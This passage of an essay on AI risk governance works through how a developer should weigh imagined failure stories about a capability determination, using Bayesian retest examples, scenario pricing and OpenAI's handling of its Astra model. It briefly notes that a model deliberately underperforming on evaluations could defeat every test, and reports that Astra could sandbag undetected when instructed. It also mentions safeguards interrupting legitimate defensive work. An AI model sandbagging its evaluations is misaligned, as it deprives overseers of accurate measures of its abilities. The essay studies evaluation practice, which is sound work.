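Let W mean that the determination is wrong and L4 is above the threshold. Let H mean that the stipulated harm happens within a year of release. The challengers assume H, so their stories can at most support an estimate of P(W | H), the chance that the determination was wrong given that the harm occurred. Larkfield needs P(W), the chance that the determination is wrong given what people know today, and P(H), the chance of the harm.

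Suppose P(W) is 10%. If L4 is above the threshold, the chance of the harm within the year is 1 in 1,000. If L4 is below, the chance is 1 in 100,000, because trained attackers might still use it as they did in Story C. Then

P(H) = 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.00001 = 0.000109,

P(W | H) = (0.10 × 0.001) ÷ 0.000109 ≈ 0.92.

A challenger would be right that such a disaster would almost certainly mean Larkfield had misjudged L4. But the determination would still be 90% likely to be correct, and the disaster would have about a 1 in 9,200 chance of happening. Even if the determination had only a 1% chance of being wrong, that chance would rise to about 50% if the disaster happened.

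The same goes for the number of challengers who agree. Four of the eight blamed premise 1. Larkfield can use that count to decide where to look first, but not to infer a 50% chance that premise 1 is false, because the organiser told all eight to assume a disaster.

The mere existence of a convincing story is weak evidence too, since people who are asked to explain a failure usually manage it. Suppose challengers come up with at least one convincing story for 95% of wrong determinations and for 80% of right ones. Hearing such a story should then raise Larkfield's estimate from 10% to only about 12%:

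(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.117.

A story deserves more weight if it reveals a fact the person making the estimate had overlooked, such as the missing search tool in Story A. That fact would count just as much if someone had found it by rereading the file.

The 10% estimate should come from someone who wrote none of the stories, and preferably before that person reads them, because explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. A developer could start from how often its earlier determinations turned out to be wrong, but few developers have made or checked enough determinations to know that rate.

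### What a retest adds

Larkfield decides to run the larger trial, with 60 novices in each group and better tools. Suppose this retest detects the ability 70% of the time if L4 has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if L4 doesn't. Suppose also that there are 1,000 determinations like this one, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Retest finds the ability | Retest is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
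| Determination wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Determination right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

After a clean retest, the chance that the determination is wrong falls to 30 in 885, or about 3%. After a positive retest, it rises to 70 in 115, or about 61%. Larkfield would then have good reason to act as if L4 were dangerous, but the determination would still have a 39% chance of being right.

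Both results depend on the starting estimate. If Larkfield had started at 5%, a positive retest would raise its estimate only to 42%. If it had started at 30%, a clean retest would leave its estimate at 12%, which is higher than the starting estimate in the main example. Two people who disagree about the starting estimate can therefore reasonably favor different actions after the same retest.

The calculation also assumes that the retest can detect what the first test missed. Suppose both trials use the same harmless stand-in task, and the task leaves out the step where most beginners get stuck. If L4 is dangerous because it helps with that step, neither trial can detect the danger, and the retest will come out positive only by chance, 5% of the time.

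| Share of wrong determinations due to a weakness that the retest shares | Chance that the retest finds the ability when it is there | Chance of being wrong after a clean retest | Chance of being wrong after a positive retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Half | 37.5% | 6.8% | 45% |
| Four-fifths | 18% | 8.8% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If every wrong determination came from the shared weakness, Larkfield would learn nothing from the retest, however many people took part. If half of them did, repeating the retest would help only a little. A second clean retest would lower the chance that the determination is wrong from 6.8% to 5.8%, and no number of further clean retests could bring it below about 5.3%.

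A model that underperforms on purpose would create a shared weakness of this kind, because it could do so in every test. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to.

Before the retest, the organiser should write down everything the two tests have in common: the task, the volunteers, the tools, the graders and the version of the model. If the cause in a failure story is on the list, the retest can't check that story until Larkfield changes that item. A bigger trial with the same task would be enough to check Story B, in which the first test had too few volunteers and didn't account for those who gave up. Checking a story about the missing step would require a new task.

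Even a good estimate of P(W) doesn't settle what to do. Let C be the cost of precautions and L the expected loss from going without them if the determination is wrong. If the precautions would prevent all of that loss, they are worth having when

P(W) × L > C.

At 61%, L needs to be only about 1.6 times C to justify the precaution. At 3.4%, it needs to be about 30 times C, which is still easy to imagine when the loss could be thousands of lives and the precaution is a few weeks' delay. A clean retest may therefore be a good reason to believe the determination without being enough to justify dropping a minor safeguard.

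### Putting numbers on the stories

The chances of harm are the weakest figures in the example because nobody has a record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks to count. Carpenter and colleagues propose a standing process for estimating such figures. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters then give each scenario a probability and a loss. Decision-makers receive summary statistics, and the groups repeat the cycle as new scenarios come in.

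The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A risk analyst who counts only past events will estimate the danger from a new technology as close to zero. Events that nobody has imagined get no probability in a risk estimate. Each round of scenario writing moves some of them into the imagined group, where someone can estimate how likely they are.

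The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random, N(t) of them by time t, and each causes a loss Z. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

and the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. Applied to Larkfield's three stories, with invented figures that add up to roughly the 1 in 9,200 above, the estimates might look like this.

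| Story | Chance within the year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: better tools | 6 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.12 |
| B: trial too small | 4 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| C: trained attackers | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.15 |

Only one in eight challengers wrote Story C, and the underwriters here think it is the least likely story. It still accounts for the largest share of expected deaths, because they assume that trained attackers could do more damage. A developer that ranked the stories by how many challengers wrote each one would have put it last.

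Carpenter and colleagues argue that the people who write the scenarios should not be the ones who estimate their probabilities. They also argue that the process can calm people down, because a structured scenario limits how probable anyone can reasonably think it is. Even a gripping story with six steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the last, has only a 1.6% chance of happening.

A formal model supports the proposal, but the paper offers no evidence that underwriters have priced AI catastrophes well. Their figures for Story C could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and if the chance were 1 in a million, the story would drop to the bottom of the table. The total also leaves out every story that nobody wrote. I would trust such estimates more to show which assumptions matter most, and to expose disagreements hidden by the word "unlikely", than to show that a model is safe enough.

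### What can happen to a story

Each failure story should leave the exercise with a recorded outcome. Five cover most cases.

| Outcome | When it fits | Larkfield's example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by existing evidence | A record already contradicts the story. | Someone suspects that the specialists tested an early version of L4. Dated logs show that they used the release version. |
| Sent for a new test | The story predicts a result that nobody has looked for. | Story B leads to the larger trial. |
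| Met with a wider safety margin | The story describes a gradual change that will probably happen. | Story A describes tools that will improve after release. |
| Treated as "cannot rule out" | The story survives the quick checks, and a decisive test will take too long to wait for. | L4 gets extra precautions while the larger trial runs. |
| Grounds for reversal | New evidence makes it likely that the model is above the threshold. | The trial finds a clear gain, and a second test with a different task confirms it. |

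Existing evidence can rebut a story only if it would have looked different had the story been true. Larkfield's first trial doesn't rebut Story B, because Story B is that the trial was too small to show anything. Developers will be tempted to conclude that existing evidence is enough, since that requires nothing more of them, so the organiser should ask the challenger whether the rebuttal is good enough and record any disagreement.

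For the safety margin, suppose Larkfield reruns its benchmark with a search tool and repeated attempts, and L4's score rises from 58% to 64%. Human specialists average 70%. If better tools added ten points to the scores of Larkfield's earlier models in the year after release, L4 could match the specialists in about seven months. Larkfield could make the determination expire after six months. It could instead require a score of 60% or less at release, which L4 would not meet, to leave room for a year of improvement.

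*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argued for larger buffers of this sort at the higher safety levels of Anthropic's original policy, along with longer testing and staged release. Anthropic has since dropped its fixed margin. A margin based on the measured gains of earlier models would at least give critics something to check, though the next model may gain more than they did.

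"Cannot rule out" means that the developer applies precautions without claiming that the model is above the threshold. The status needs an end date and a named test that could end it. Without them, a developer could leave a model in this status for years and never make the judgement its policy calls for.

Larkfield should reverse the determination because of evidence about the model, not because of the failure story. At 61%, it might reverse at once or keep L4 under "cannot rule out" until it has the results of a second test. It should choose between these rules before it sees the result, when nobody knows which choice would delay the launch.

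Story C fits none of the five outcomes neatly, because L4 could be below the threshold and still help trained attackers. Larkfield can test technicians. If L4 helps them a lot, Larkfield can narrow the determination to say that L4 gives no significant help to novices, state that this doesn't hold for technicians, and reconsider the threshold. It should then base L4's safeguards on what L4 can help technicians do, even if the new threshold isn't ready.

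### Who decides, and by when

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning further evidence such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, jointly approve the company's risk reports and then send them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

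Neither policy mentions failure stories, but both provide a way to report them. OpenAI's testers can attach "noteworthy observations" to the results they give the advisory group, and Anthropic collects internal feedback on gaps and weak methods in each draft risk report. The chief executive and the officer receive that feedback with the draft, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards. A story reported either way will reach someone who can delay a release.

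Neither the evaluators who wrote the determination nor the person responsible for the launch should decide on each story. A workable timetable would allow a week for the quick checks and finish them before release. If a decisive test needs longer, the precautions should apply automatically until the results are in. Otherwise, a busy team could release the model without precautions by never getting round to the test.

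When the decision-maker rejects a story, the record can be short. For example:

> Story D is that L4 is more capable in languages other than English, and the testers used only English. The head of security rejected it on 20 November 2026 because the benchmark team also ran L4 in six other languages, and English gave the highest score. The challenger accepts this for the benchmark but not for the novice trial. A higher score in another language on any later test would reopen the story, and it is due for review in May 2027.

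With such a record, someone who investigates a later failure can see what Larkfield knew when it rejected the story, and won't have to guess whether the warning was obvious. The record also exposes bad habits. It might show, for example, that one person rejected thirty stories in a row for lack of evidence without ordering any tests that could have produced it.

### Twenty-five days with Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest public example of a developer acting on doubt before resolving it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and most of the evidence was only days old.

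OpenAI began taking precautions while the question was still open. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

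OpenAI said that by 18 August a significant number of workloads were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

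Some of the slowdown had another cause. OpenAI had stopped certain training runs for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced a decision on Astra, and said that the new safety requirements were in place by then.

In the meantime, OpenAI collected more evidence. It rebuilt a benchmark that Astra might have seen in training, and had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, and released it two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

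The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI combined these results with benchmark scores and made a judgement, as its framework allows, evidently without waiting for Astra to break into a long list of targets.

The framework already gave OpenAI a basis for acting early, since it requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as for those that have reached it. But in April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, and in August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, it was still planning the update. Axios reported that most of the document dated to 2023. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of its precautions in the same weeks it needed them. A developer that wants to use "cannot rule out" should list its precautions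 beforehand.

Astra is a precedent for the interim status but not for the pre-mortem, because the process started with new test results rather than an imagined disaster. OpenAI also had no earlier finding about Astra to defend, which must have made it easier to admit doubt than it would be for a developer that had already published a below-threshold rating for a released model. Since Astra turned out to reach the threshold, the case doesn't show what evidence OpenAI would have accepted for lifting the precautions.

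### What the rules require

A developer may have to reopen a determination even if it doesn't want to. The rules that apply in 2026 are mostly triggered by new models, changed models and real incidents. Most of them give less weight to a good argument that an old finding was mistaken.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to discuss whether its publicly deployed models have crossed the relevant thresholds, so every determination gets at least a nominal review twice a year. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither rule covers new doubts about the biological abilities of a model that is already deployed. Anthropic could act on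 such doubts at once, but its policy would let it wait for the next report.

Anthropic's rules require external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at any time. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to publish their comments, including any disagreement with the main claims.

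Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on models it expected to build, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Either way, a disputed finding about biology wouldn't trigger a review by itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome the risk reports but object that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They wrote about an earlier version of the policy, but the conditions for a mandatory review remain narrow.

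OpenAI's framework has no fixed schedule for revisiting a finding. It applies to each new frontier model, to any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as releasing its weights, and to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, and commits OpenAI to watching for better techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". Story A would fit this provision well if the better tools appeared. The advisory group can use a fast track in urgent cases, including when OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety changes.

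The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to respond to a failure story. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include serious incidents, near misses, better evaluation methods and other reasons to think that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A fault in the assessment that someone found by imagining a disaster might meet that test, but the imagined disaster alone wouldn't.

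Signatories to the code must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A pre-mortem is a natural way to write that list. Larkfield could include "ordinary users can run L4 for hours with a search tool and a second copy to check its work", and would then have to update its report when such software appeared. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

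California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A failure story isn't an incident, and the law as enacted imposes no general duty to reopen the assessment of an unchanged model.

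Two of the law's provisions could still matter. The first defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition, so a story about a harm too small for a company's threshold may still fall within the law. The second forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would take both a legal and a moral risk if it knew of a serious, unanswered story and told the public that nobody had found a weakness in its determination.

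OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how its practices fit both sets of rules, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions. The company may be moving towards earlier checks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this. If it adopts such a rule, challengers could attack the safety argument before the model is finished, when plans are easier to change.

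### The objection that it looks for only one kind of error

A pre-mortem on a below-threshold determination can only find reasons why the model might be more dangerous than the developer thought, and no one is asked to explain why it might be less dangerous. A developer that holds one before every release may become more cautious regardless of what its models can do. That caution can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some of it at launch, including work by people defending computer systems.

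Repeated retesting can overturn a sound determination by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer that runs ten independent retests on a sound determination has about a 40% chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If it reverses the determination whenever any retest is positive, enough failure stories, each prompting a retest, will overturn almost any determination. Larkfield should decide beforehand how it will combine the results, and should follow up a single positive result with a different kind of test.

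A single retest has no such bias if it is interpreted honestly. Larkfield has an 88.5% chance of a clean result, which would lower its estimate to 3.4%, and an 11.5% chance of a positive one, which would raise it to 61%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 10%, which is where Larkfield started. The exercise pushes towards caution only if people treat the stories as evidence or ignore the clean results.

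The more direct reply is to run the same exercise on above-threshold findings. The organiser would tell challengers that a model rated above the threshold turned out to be well below it and that the restrictions kept thousands of researchers from using it, then ask them to explain the mistake. For Astra's Critical rating, a challenger might suggest that the experts who led the assessments steered the model more than they realised, whereas the threshold describes a model working without human intervention. OpenAI could check this by repeating the assessments without the experts. AISI later found that Astra could break into a hardened network, which counts against the story, but nobody had that result in September.

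The two exercises don't need equal effort. A developer already has strong reasons to look for evidence that its model is below a threshold, since a finding that it is above can delay a release and require expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund recount Anthropic's own argument that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Kasirzadeh proposes to counter that incentive by tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its risk classifications, and by having outside panels refine the criteria. Wrongly finding that a model is below a threshold could also do more harm than the opposite error, since a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction after a few months but can't undo a mass-casualty attack.

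These are reasons to spend more on one exercise than the other, but they don't justify a lower standard of evidence for alarming stories. An organiser can check for that by giving two groups of challengers the same file on the same model. One group supposes the model proved more dangerous than the developer thought, and the other supposes it proved less dangerous. If outside readers find both sets of stories equally convincing, the stories probably come more from the challengers' ingenuity than from the file, and the developer should wait for the tests before changing the determination in either direction.
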